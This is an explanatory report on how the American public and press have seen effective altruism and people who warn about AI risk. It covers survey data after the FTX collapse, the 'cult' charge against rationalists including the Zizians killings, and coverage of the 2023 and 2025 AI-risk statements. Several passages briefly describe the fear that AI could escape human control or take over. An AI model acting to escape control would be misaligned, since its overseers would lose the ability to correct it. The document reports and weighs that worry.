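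YouGov's figures do not suggest that the scandal made effective altruism better known either. In November 2022, just after the collapse, 28% of respondents said they were familiar with it. Eleven months later, during Bankman-Fried's trial, 22% did. Each sample had about 1,000 people, so much of that drop could be sampling error.

### How many people connected effective altruism with FTX

The scandal was much better known than the movement. In November 2022, 59% of Americans told YouGov they had heard at least a little about FTX's bankruptcy. Rethink Priorities found that in early 2025, 20% claimed to have heard of Bankman-Fried and 16% of FTX. Only 1–2% claimed to have heard of MacAskill or of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, about the same share as claimed to recognise a person the researchers had invented.

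In a survey of American university students in the months after FTX collapsed, only 13 of the 233 who had heard of effective altruism (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it was or where they had first heard of it. This probably understates the damage to the movement's reputation, because a student who learned about it in a philosophy class in 2021 and thought less of it after FTX would have had no reason to mention FTX in either answer. A better question would have been whether students had any concerns about the movement.

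FTX seems to have strongly affected the views of people who connected it with effective altruism. In Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* survey of 2024, nine people alluded to FTX when explaining effective altruism. All nine disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of the people in the aware group who did so. The researchers also counted a reference to a scandal as good evidence that someone had heard of effective altruism, which put people who knew of it only through FTX in the stringent group. This helps to explain why that group was less favourable (51% positive and 38% negative) than the permissive group (70% and 22%). The figures therefore don't show that people like effective altruism less as they learn more about it.

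The 2025 survey points the same way. Among people who met the stringent standard, those who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 for those who hadn't. The difference is too large to be chance, but FTX may not have caused all of it. People who remember a failed cryptocurrency exchange probably follow business news and may be harder to impress in general. Even so, 65–70% of those who knew of the movement in 2025 viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively.

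Effective altruists took the scandal much harder than the public did. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, based on a December 2022 survey of the movement, found that satisfaction with the community had fallen by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale. Among those who rated their satisfaction both before and after the crisis, 43% gave a lower score for afterwards and 4% gave a higher one. About half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's leaders and central organisations. Rethink Priorities reported that in a later survey 41% agreed that effective altruism had a "vacuum of leadership", while 22% disagreed. EA Funds, a platform for giving to the movement's causes, had about 20% fewer monthly donors in September 2023 than a year earlier.

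### What the surveys can't show about influential people

A national survey is a poor way to study a small group. If 1% of 5,600 respondents know about effective altruism, the survey's evidence on informed opinion comes from about 56 people. Hardly any of them will be members of Congress, newspaper editors or AI researchers, whose opinions of the movement probably matter most for AI policy.

Awareness of effective altruism rises with education and income, and in 2025 men were two to three times as likely as women to know about it. Awareness was higher still among people who had attended top-ranked universities, and Rethink Priorities' work on elite campuses suggests that more than 10% of students there may know of it. Some effective altruists have reported that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. These reports are hearsay but plausible, since a congressional aide considering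 working with an organisation has good reason to look up who funded it.

The OpenAI affair probably reached the same kind of people. A commenter on *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* had known the term since being a student in the early 2010s, but only looked into what it meant after the board fired Altman. Someone like that first learned about the movement through a boardroom dispute, although it had spent most of its money on other things. By 2025, 62% of Americans had heard of OpenAI, but almost none of them knew the movement that commentators had blamed for its crisis.

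### What people think when someone describes it to them

Most Americans like the idea of effective altruism when they first hear it. At the end of the 2025 survey, the researchers gave a short description to respondents who had not heard of it. They estimated that 57% of such people would react positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively. YouGov, using its own short definition, found 61% approval just after FTX collapsed and 67% a year later.

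These figures depend heavily on how the surveys described effective altruism. YouGov asked about doing the most good possible with given resources, which is hard to object to, and mentioned no particular cause. Rethink Priorities' description began with comparing charities and named AI only at the end, as an example of a long-term risk. These answers don't show whether respondents would have been less enthusiastic about a movement that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing an AI catastrophe.

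People were less keen on some of the specifics. In 2024, most respondents rejected the view that, because Americans are rich by world standards, it is possible and morally good for most of them to give 10% of their income to people in low-income countries. Members of Giving What We Can pledge something similar. About 69% of Americans would support donations to cancer research more strongly than donations to global health, and AI risk ranked in the bottom half of ten causes by importance. Some of this may be because Americans seem to greatly underestimate how their incomes compare with those of people elsewhere, though people who know exactly how rich they are can still decide that they owe more to their neighbours.

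Support had also begun to differ by party. In 2024, 73% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans responded positively to the description, and in 2025 the figures were 67% and 50%. Still, only 10% of Republicans responded negatively. AI risk on its own divided the parties much less than climate change did.

### Why weighing costs and benefits can sound cold

Effective altruists often talk about saving lives in terms of dollars, probabilities and numbers of people. This may put listeners off even when they agree with the conclusion, because people judge whether someone can be trusted by how that person reasons about morality.

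Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett (2016) tested this in *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments*. They used dilemmas such as the one in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Participants learned how other people had responded and then judged them. Across five studies, they saw those who would not sacrifice the man as more moral and more trustworthy than those who would, and preferred them as partners. They also entrusted more money to people who had refused to make the sacrifice, in a game where a player hands over money and relies on someone else to return a fair share.

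When someone agreed to sacrifice one person to save five, participants also trusted them more if they had found the choice difficult than if it had seemed easy. Perhaps hesitation reassures us that a friend who might one day have a reason to harm us would not do so lightly.

*Does Maximizing Good Make People Look Bad?* (Montealegre et al., 2020) reports a similar result for charitable giving, which, unlike pushing a man off a bridge, kills nobody. Participants thought less of the moral character of donors who chose by deliberating about effectiveness than of donors who chose out of empathy. So the deliberation that makes effective altruists' giving more useful can also make them seem less kind. Someone whose mother died of cancer may take a calm explanation of why cancer research is a poor use of money as a sign that the speaker doesn't care.

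FTX may have made this worse by appearing to confirm what people already feared about those who make moral decisions by calculation. In its November 2022 poll, YouGov asked whether it is ever justifiable to steal from one innocent person to improve the lives of 100 others. Almost half of Americans (48%) said never, 33% said sometimes or always, and the rest didn't know. Someone who already suspects that effective altruists would justify such a theft will find Bankman-Fried a convincing example.

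Still, coldness can't be the main reason effective altruism wasn't more popular. Most people who read about comparing charities by their impact per dollar, in a description that didn't mention trolley problems or fraud, said they liked the idea.

### Unknown more than misunderstood

Up to 2025, about 98% of Americans could not give even a loosely recognisable account of effective altruism. Effective altruists who feel that the public misunderstood them in those years are therefore mostly wrong, at least about the United States, because most people had never heard of the movement. Most of the few who could describe it approved of it. Some of the others disapproved because a major donor to the movement had committed an enormous fraud, and better explanations would not remove that reason. Misunderstanding better describes the reaction of some commentators in 2023, who treated a dispute about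 Altman's honesty as a plot by people afraid of AI.

The latest of these surveys ended in April 2025, well over a year before the US government attacked effective altruism by name, so its figures may now be out of date. Singer (2026) writes in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that the movement has majority support among people familiar with its principles. This fits the 2025 results but doesn't show how many people are familiar with those principles. Olvera writes that a movement which funded bednets and cheap housing is now known for saying that AI will kill everyone. If that is right, many Americans are first hearing of effective altruism through its most disputed cause, and they may not share the approval that people gave to a description of cost-effective charities.

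## Why people who warn about AI are called a cult

Critics usually have two reasons for calling people who warn about AI existential risk a cult. The warning sounds like prophecy, since these people say that something far more powerful than us may soon arrive and either save humanity or destroy it. It also spread through a close-knit community with its own texts, vocabulary and shared houses. Critics gained a third reason in early 2025, when news organisations began to report on the Zizians, a small group that had broken away from the rationalist community and that investigators have linked to six deaths.

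### What outsiders see

The rationalist community has an obvious founder figure in Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught and never went to high school or university. His long series of essays on how to think, known as the Sequences, drew the community together, and to a newcomer everyone else seems to have read them.

Yudkowsky also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction of more than 600,000 words that he finished in 2015. In it, Harry has been raised by a scientist and runs experiments on magic. Readers learn, for example, that a good test of an idea is one that could prove it wrong. The book is a sensible way to teach reasoning to clever teenagers, and it brought many people to LessWrong. But a politician who already thinks that killer machines belong in films won't take the danger more seriously after learning that a leading authority on it wrote Harry Potter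 fan fiction.

Rationalists' vocabulary can also make them sound like a cult. They "update" where others change their minds, and they call the entire future of the observable universe the "lightcone". In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan, a member of the community, quotes Mike Blume, who lived in Benton House, the first rationalist group house. Blume recalls getting himself out of bed by telling himself that the lightcone depended on it. He was depressed and unemployed at the time, and the thought helped him learn to program. To an outsider, his story could easily sound like a convert's testimony.

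Rationalist writing can put people off too. The journalist Max Read, who spent a week on the community's forums for a newsletter about the Zizians, found "some of the most tediously knotty prose imaginable". In *Rat Traps*, Han treats rationalist blogging as a genre and argues that genres are especially likely to decline as fans imitate them if they are easy to enter and depend partly on cleverness. An outsider may have to read a very long post full of private terms to follow an argument about AI that would take a page in plain English.

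In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to create it. The idea closely resembles a doctrine of hell. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea for several years. Few rationalists ever believed it, but the ban made it famous as "Roko's basilisk".

None of this is relevant to the six steps of the argument that AI could end human control. But most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, so many people who came across one of these stories would have known nothing else about the movement.

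### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists around the blogger Ziz LaSota, who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to take part in effective altruism and the rationalist community. LaSota taught that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and conflicting interests. Its members do not call themselves Zizians. LaSota's lawyers deny that she and her friends formed a cult, according to a June 2026 Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

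The violence began with a dispute between tenants and a landlord. In November 2022, three people associated with the group were living on Curtis Lind's land in Vallejo, California, and the sheriff's office was due to evict them in two days. Courthouse News reports that one of them asked Lind to look at a leak, and that someone hit him on the head when he bent down. He woke with a samurai sword through his torso and the three tenants standing over him with knives. Lind drew a gun, killed one tenant, Emma Borhanian, and wounded another.

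Lind was going to testify at the trial of the other two, but someone stabbed him to death in January 2025. Three days later, in Vermont, US Border Patrol agent David Maland pulled over a car carrying two people connected with the group. Maland and one of the two, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in the shootout that followed. Investigators also linked the group to the fatal shooting of a member's parents, Richard and Rita Zajko, at their Pennsylvania home on New Year's Eve 2022.

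By the latest reports, from the autumn of 2026, none of the murder cases had reached a verdict.

| Who died | Who faces a murder charge | Where the case stands |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, November 2022 | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, on the theory that their attack on Lind caused her death | Trial due to start in January 2027 |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022 | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko, since June 2026 | Awaiting trial; she denies any involvement |
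| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Awaiting trial |
| David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut, for Maland's death | Not guilty plea; possible death penalty |

*‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) reports that the hearing in Youngblut's case on 28 September was the first in just over a year, and that the judge, worried about delays in sharing evidence, set another for 23 November. Youngblut's lawyers dispute part of the official account. They argue that federal agents tried to detain the pair for "alien smuggling" although they knew that Bauckholt, a German, had a valid visa (Elder-Connors, 2026, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*).

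LaSota faces gun and trespassing charges. The Baltimore Banner reported in 2026 that her exact role was unclear and that prosecutors had not charged her with any of the deaths. A judge has since granted her lawyers' request for an evaluation of whether she is fit to stand trial.

Some coverage made the group sound even more murderous than the charges do. Read calls it a cult "implicated in at least six murders", but two of the six dead, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were associates of the group, and Lind said he shot Borhanian in self-defense. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025), which draws on court documents and transcripts, is more careful. It describes people who appear linked to the group and who have been charged, or named as persons of interest, in connection with six deaths.

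The coverage also made AI central to the story. In July 2025 the *New York Times* ran the headline "She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then the Killings Started", and the *Guardian* had used a very similar one in March. But prosecutors and police have described killings connected to an eviction, a witness about to testify, a traffic stop and a daughter's estrangement from her parents. The Associated Press lists AI last among the group's radical beliefs, after veganism, animal rights and gender identity. Someone who read only the headlines could reasonably have concluded that people had killed to stop AI, but prosecutors have not charged anyone with killing for that reason.

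### What other rationalists did about the group

Rationalists had been wary of LaSota for years before the killings. The Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, runs workshops on clear thinking. Its co-founder Anna Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of one programme because of LaSota's strange beliefs and behaviour, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to its events.

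In 2019 LaSota and three others protested at a CFAR retreat, two of them in robes and masks. They accused CFAR and Yudkowsky's institute of discriminating against transgender women and misusing donations, and police arrested all four. An anonymous rationalist then published a warning about the group, coining the name "Zizians" and calling them a cult. Rationalists were therefore the first to use the word for this group, several years before most newspapers had heard of it.

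Snyder dictated a letter from jail to Yudkowsky, saying he had once been a follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it and said, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

The commentator Ian Leslie writes that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians, but he agrees with Brennan that the case is not a complete anomaly. Any large community can produce a few violent people, and it is fair to judge it by how it treats them. The more serious charge is that the rationalist community keeps producing groups that harm their members, because then something about the community itself may be responsible.

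### The case that AI doom is a religion

Scholars of religion noticed the resemblance long before the Zizians. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared popular books by roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both describe a flawed present, a sudden break in history, and a perfect new world in which people will have better bodies or no bodies. Geraci also argued that these promises helped win prestige and funding for research.

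The anthropologist Beth Singler has compared Roko's basilisk with Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward and punishment are infinite. Both are arguments for changing your life because of an unlikely event with enormous stakes. Singler's work suggests that people who consider themselves entirely secular can still borrow religious ways of thinking about the future, often without noticing.

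Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, calls effective altruism a cult and longtermism a dangerous secular creed in a series of essays. Torres points to the promise of a vast, blissful future among the stars, the threat of losing it forever, and the reverence for a few thinkers who claim to know how to secure it. Torres argues that believers may come to excuse terrible things if almost any present sacrifice is small compared with trillions of future lives. Torres also says that the community punishes criticism.

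That last complaint has some independent support. In 2021, existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticising how their field was run. They reported that some colleagues had urged them not to publish it, and that senior scholars had privately expressed fear of losing effective altruist funding if they criticised the movement's central figures.

In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, published the fullest version of the critique, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope to use technology to transform human beings or to spread intelligence through the universe. Gebru and Torres argue that all seven movements share people, money and a goal, and that they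 descend from twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 2023 Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, apologised for a racist email he had sent to an extropian mailing list in the 1990s.

According to Gebru and Torres, these beliefs started the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task. Some people want to build it first because they expect it to bring paradise, and others because they fear it and want to make sure it is safe. Gebru and Torres argue that talk of saving humanity distracts from workers whom AI companies underpay and people whom biased systems harm. They think companies should instead build tools with limited, defined purposes, because engineers normally test a product against the job it is meant to do, and nobody can do this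 for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

The history explains a good deal about who founded the AI companies, and it is fair to ask whether the founders' hopes have affected their judgment. But the acronym groups people who want very different things. Some singularitarians want to build powerful AI as fast as possible, while Yudkowsky argued in a bestselling 2025 book that governments should stop anyone from building it. A movement's historical roots in eugenics also don't commit its members to eugenics, and a donor who pays for bednets because they save children's lives has nothing obvious in common with Huxley.

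The engineering objection, that general AI is too broad to test, is the strongest part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on this history. It also supports stopping companies from building general AI, a policy that many people who fear extinction would welcome because they think such AI might escape human control.

Geraci's parallel is a good reason to be suspicious of one's own hopes and fears, but a warning can sound apocalyptic and still be correct. Physicists who warned about nuclear war were worried about real weapons, even though they also described a sudden end to the world, based on knowledge that few others had. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published a Doomsday Clock since 1947.

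### Why some rationalist groups go wrong

In an essay, Brennan takes the cult charge more seriously than most insiders do. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with the Zizians and other groups on the edge of the community, and also spoke to people who knew it in its early years. By Brennan's count, the community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some of these groups seem to have been harmless.

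Two of the others did serious harm without killing anyone. Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, based its philosophy partly on a role-playing game, and members came under the control of its leader, Brent Dill. Leverage Research tried to work out a complete theory of human psychology. Its staff tested their ideas on one another in sessions that could last many hours, and some came to believe that mental processes could pass between people like demons. No single person was responsible for the harm at Leverage. One trainer who put a colleague through a six-hour session was having panic attacks from the sessions she had undergone herself.

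According to Brennan, the groups that went wrong did so partly because they attracted vulnerable people. The Sequences seem to promise that people can learn to think well enough to solve their own problems and help decide humanity's future. This appeals most to people with serious problems, and many members of these groups were poor, mentally ill or estranged from their families. Transgender people, whose families often cut them off, were particularly likely to join. People with nowhere else to go find it harder to leave when a group mistreats them.

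The community's own virtues can then make things worse. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on all the implications of a belief, and "agency", which includes a willingness to break ordinary rules to reach a goal. They also learn to distrust conventional experts. Some then discover that they can't do better alone, so they look for somebody who can. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both the Zizians and Leverage, told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

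To people who fear that AI may soon wipe out humanity, ordinary work can seem pointless, but most people lack the skills for AI safety research. Some attach themselves to any project that claims to help, or spend hours trying to fix whatever in their own minds is stopping them from helping. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians thought the huge stakes made small things seem big, so that an argument about who washed the dishes could feel about as big as a gunfight with the police.

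Brennan's interviewees also blamed the habit of weighing harms against benefits. Dill persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would do wonderful things once he was no longer depressed. If that was true, almost any amount of their time and money was worth spending on him. Experiments on trolley problems found that people distrust those who make moral decisions by calculation, and this case is a good example of why.

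The groups that stayed healthy had something to do in the outside world. Residents of Benton House learned to drive and got their first programming jobs. Even within Leverage, the team developing a cryptocurrency worked better than the teams that mainly studied their own members. Programmers can see whether their program runs, but people can build on a theory about a housemate's hidden motives for months without checking it against any evidence.

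Brennan had unusual access because the interviewees included former partners and other people from Brennan's circle. But ten interviews can't show whether rationalists form more harmful groups than other people. That would require counting such groups among, say, churches, yoga studios and start-ups of similar size. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about. That may be right, although half a dozen harmful groups is a lot for such a small community.

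### Whether the word "cult" fits

People use "cult" for anything from a murderous sect to a popular film, so it helps to test the label against a definition. The sociologist Janja Lalich, a former member of a cultic political party, proposed one in *Bounded Choice* (2004). In her account, a high-control group has a leader with charismatic authority, a belief system that explains everything and demands personal transformation, a system of control that includes rules and punishments, and a system of influence in which members press one another to conform. When all four work together, she argues, members can barely imagine leaving.

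**Charismatic authority.** Yudkowsky has admirers, but Brennan reports that he avoids efforts to organise the community, spends his time with people who disagree with him, and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. Effective altruism is led even more loosely. After FTX collapsed, more of its members agreed than disagreed that it had a "vacuum of leadership", a complaint that would be unusual in a cult. Dill fits this part of the definition well. The authorities describe LaSota as a leader, but Snyder reportedly never met her and knew her ideas from her blog.

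Cults are often said to have a belief system that explains everything. This fits some rationalists quite well, because they hope to become better thinkers and believe that the whole future is at stake. It fits effective altruists less well, because they divide almost evenly between helping people now and protecting the long-term future. Someone who gives a tenth of their income to malaria charities and otherwise lives like their neighbours has not changed their life very much.

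**Control.** The wider communities clearly don't control their members as a cult does. Nobody stops a member from leaving, and Giving What We Can cannot see most of what its members donate. Leverage came much closer, because it supplied many researchers with their work, housing, meals, therapy and friends, and some felt helpless after they left. Dill exercised control more deliberately. When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill would consult several others and send whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector.

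**Influence.** The critics have a better case here. A young AI safety researcher in Berkeley may live with other rationalists, date one, and rely on a salary from a funder that their friends advise. Disagreement can then feel risky even if nobody threatens them. Brennan notes that many effective altruists defer to more experienced members, though they often criticise the habit themselves. Cremer and Kemp's account suggests that some people were afraid to speak. University departments and political parties have similar problems, but fewer of them also provide housing for their members.

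By this definition, Black Lotus and parts of Leverage were high-control groups or close to it, but effective altruism and the rationalist community as a whole are not. The Zizians are hard to classify. In 2025, Brennan knew of no former members and acknowledged that any account of life inside the group was speculative. One of the four people arrested at the 2019 protest has since told *Rolling Stone* about breaking contact with the group in 2022, before the attack on Lind.

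Brennan doubts that control explains what the Zizians did. Many academics who study such groups treat the beliefs as excuses and look for the real cause in threats, lack of sleep, isolation or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees thought the beliefs came first. In the Zizians' case, Brennan blames a version of decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. The theory that inspired them holds, roughly, that you should choose as if other people can predict your choice. If everyone knows you never give in to threats, nobody gains by threatening you, and from this the Zizians concluded that they should always escalate.

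That reasoning fails when the other side can't predict what you will do or won't back down, and both are true of a police officer at a traffic stop. Brennan points out that group members had argued seriously for the idea for years before any violence, and that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. No court has yet decided what the defendants did or why. But if Brennan is right, the danger came partly from clever people acting on a bad argument, which a checklist for cults would not have caught.

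### Whether the source of a belief affects its truth

Even if every criticism above were correct and the people who first warned about AI were a cult, that would not show that AI is safe. We have to study AI itself to find out whether it might escape human control. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy and biblical prophecy, but his law of gravity describes the planets very well.

A better version of the criticism is that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so we should expect the next prediction to be wrong too. This record is a good reason to demand evidence before believing such a prediction. But it is weaker evidence against the next one than it seems, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to look back on it. Most failed prophets also relied on scripture or visions, whereas the argument about AI concerns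 machines that companies are building and that anyone can study.

The community's closeness does matter when someone appeals to how many thoughtful people share the worry, because they may have got it from each other. Suppose you want to know whether a car ran a red light, and at first you think it equally likely that it did or didn't. If witnesses are right 70% of the time, one witness saying it did should make you 70% confident. Three saying so independently should make you about 93% confident. But if the second and third are only repeating what the first told them, you should still be 70% confident.

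Many people who warn about AI learned the argument from the same few authors, discuss it on the same forums and receive money from the same funder. They also joined the community partly because they found the argument convincing, while readers who weren't convinced didn't join. A poll of the community would therefore find widespread agreement even if the argument were mediocre. Agreement among a hundred members is much weaker evidence for the argument than agreement among a hundred unconnected people, though this doesn't make any member's reasoning worse.

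People outside the community are a better test, and the best known are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that made modern AI possible, and neither needed effective altruists for his career or reputation. Hinton said in 2023 that he became alarmed after comparing brains with digital systems. Thousands of copies of an AI model can each learn something different and share it at once, which people cannot do. Bengio had known about the argument for years without being much moved by it, but changed his mind after ChatGPT came out.

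Their views are not completely independent of effective altruism. Bengio had read the work of Stuart Russell, whose research centre has received effective altruist funding, and Open Philanthropy was an early donor to LawZero, the AI safety organisation Bengio founded in 2025. But the donation came two years after Bengio changed his mind, so it can't have been the cause. He also knows the technology better than the people whose arguments he read, so he could judge those arguments for himself rather than just repeat them.

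The worry is also older than the community. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture, decades before Yudkowsky was born, that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5%. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has close ties to the rationalist community, and people who care about the subject may have been more willing to answer. Still, most respondents were ordinary researchers who had published at major conferences.

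Experts who reject the worry have ties of their own. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the fear of extinction, and he worked for more than a decade at Meta, which builds AI. If shared money and friends make agreement among effective altruists less convincing, they also make it less convincing when employees of AI companies agree that their products will be safe.

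## The one-sentence warnings of 2023 and 2025 and how the press reported them

People who worry about AI have twice collected signatures from famous people for a one-sentence warning. In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and company heads agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2025, a more varied group, including clergy, politicians and Prince Harry, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms every human at nearly all mental work. Both warnings made news around the world, but some stories left out important words or added claims the signatories had not made.

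### The pause letter and the 22-word statement

An earlier letter had shown the drawbacks of going into detail. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. By the end of May more than 30,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023). The signatories described an "out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful digital minds. They wanted society to enjoy "a long AI summer" with the systems it already had, and the institute published policy recommendations to go with the letter.

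This gave people plenty to disagree with. Someone could be afraid of AI and still think six months was too short to help, or that nobody could enforce a pause. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and few people at the leading AI companies signed. Musk was soon reportedly backing a competitor to ChatGPT, which made it easy to suspect he wanted time to catch up. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) later reported that Silicon Valley did not heed the call.

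*Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, is 22 words long. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact danger or what to do about it. A long list of proposals "dilutes the message", he said in an interview for *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

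The short text attracted many people who had not signed the pause letter. More than 350 signed at first, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, several professors at Chinese universities and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also among them, but no leader from Meta signed.

The center also wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts were worried. Suppose a hundred researchers each fear AI but expect the others to laugh at them. None will say anything, and each will take the others' silence as a sign that nobody else is worried. A public list of names solves this problem, even if it contains no argument. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private.

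But readers could learn from the statement only that these people were worried. It gives no probability or date, and it doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction or what anyone should do to prevent it. Someone who put the chance at 1% and wanted more research could sign it, and so could someone who put it at 50% and wanted a worldwide ban. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that company heads liked this vagueness because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. Hendrycks said he hoped the statement would inspire others to think about policies.

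Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded to the warning by saying he wanted people to be reassured that the government was looking at the issue carefully. By the autumn, existential risk had also come up in the White House and the European Parliament. The statement was not the only cause of politicians' interest, since the pause letter and the success of ChatGPT had already drawn attention to AI.

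### The 2025 call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. The sentence does not mention extinction, which appears only in an introductory paragraph, at the end of a list of concerns that starts with people becoming economically obsolete.

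This time the signatories asked for something definite, but they had no room to explain how it would work in 30 words. They did not say who would decide that scientists agreed, how much public support would be enough, or how a regulator could recognise superintelligence before somebody had built it. The word "prohibition" also caused some confusion, because it ordinarily means a ban. Stuart Russell, who signed, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

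The institute gained a much broader group of supporters. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, once an aide to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; evangelical leaders; an AI adviser to the Pope; and the actor Stephen Fry. Kahan and colleagues had recommended this variety of messengers for climate change, because people listen more readily to members of their own community. The variety also makes the warning harder to dismiss as the obsession of young men in Berkeley. One safety group said the fight was no longer "nerds versus the nerds", as reported in The Independent's *Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Will.i.am join unlikely alliance*.

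The 2025 list had less expertise and less access to the industry than the 2023 one. The heads of the three AI companies who signed in 2023 did not sign in 2025, which is unsurprising because the signatories wanted to forbid something those companies hoped to build. Hinton, Bengio and Russell did sign, but they shared the attention with people who know no more than the average reader about whether AI can be controlled. Prince Harry's signature may show that worrying about AI is respectable, but it isn't evidence that the worry is correct.

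More than 700 people signed at the launch, and the total later passed 71,000. A petition can't show what the public thinks, because only people who agree with it sign. The institute also commissioned a national poll, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This exaggerates the result, because the 95% includes everyone who did not support unregulated development.

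### What changed between the statements and the headlines

The 2023 statement was short enough for journalists to print in full, and most did. But they changed it in their headlines and opening lines, and many people read no further.

The word "risk" was the statement's only hint about probability. BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* expressed that uncertainty with "could". An Associated Press story in TribLive, *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023), mostly dropped it from the headline. Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, kept "risk" in the headline but opened with the "threat of mass extinction", a phrase that biologists use for the loss of a large share of all species. The Press Association pointed out, in LBC's *Mitigating ‘extinction’ from AI should be ‘global priority’,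 experts say* (2023), that the signatories had not specified what might become extinct. The next day the same agency's explainer, LBC's *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction* (2023), added the word "human".

Some journalists also added a date, a mechanism and a remedy that the statement left out. Roose wrote that AI "might one day" threaten humanity. NPR, in a story that MPR News published, reported that experts were warning that AI could "soon" be smarter and more powerful than us, and that it was time to impose limits so that it didn't take control or destroy the world. Some signatories did believe all this. Hinton had told NPR that AI might outperform people in as little as five years. But others had signed because the statement did not commit them to any of it.

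The comparison with nuclear war changed too. The signatories had said that both dangers should be global priorities, not that they were equally dangerous. AppleInsider wrote in *AI could lead humanity to extinction if not controlled, claims experts* that AI "will be as dangerous as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety made a similar comparison in the headline of its own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The same headline credited "Top AI Scientists" with the warning, while the *New York Times* credited "Industry Leaders". Both descriptions were accurate, but a reader who distrusts technology companies would probably react to them differently.

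In 2025 the headlines put the famous names first. The headline of O'Brien's (2025) Associated Press story in *Fortune*, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, said that they wanted a ban on superintelligence "before it destroys the world". The headline of Agence France-Presse's story in SpaceDaily, *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), left out both conditions for lifting the prohibition, and a hurried reader might have thought the "AI giants" were companies. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* was better because "for now" indicated that the ban could be lifted.

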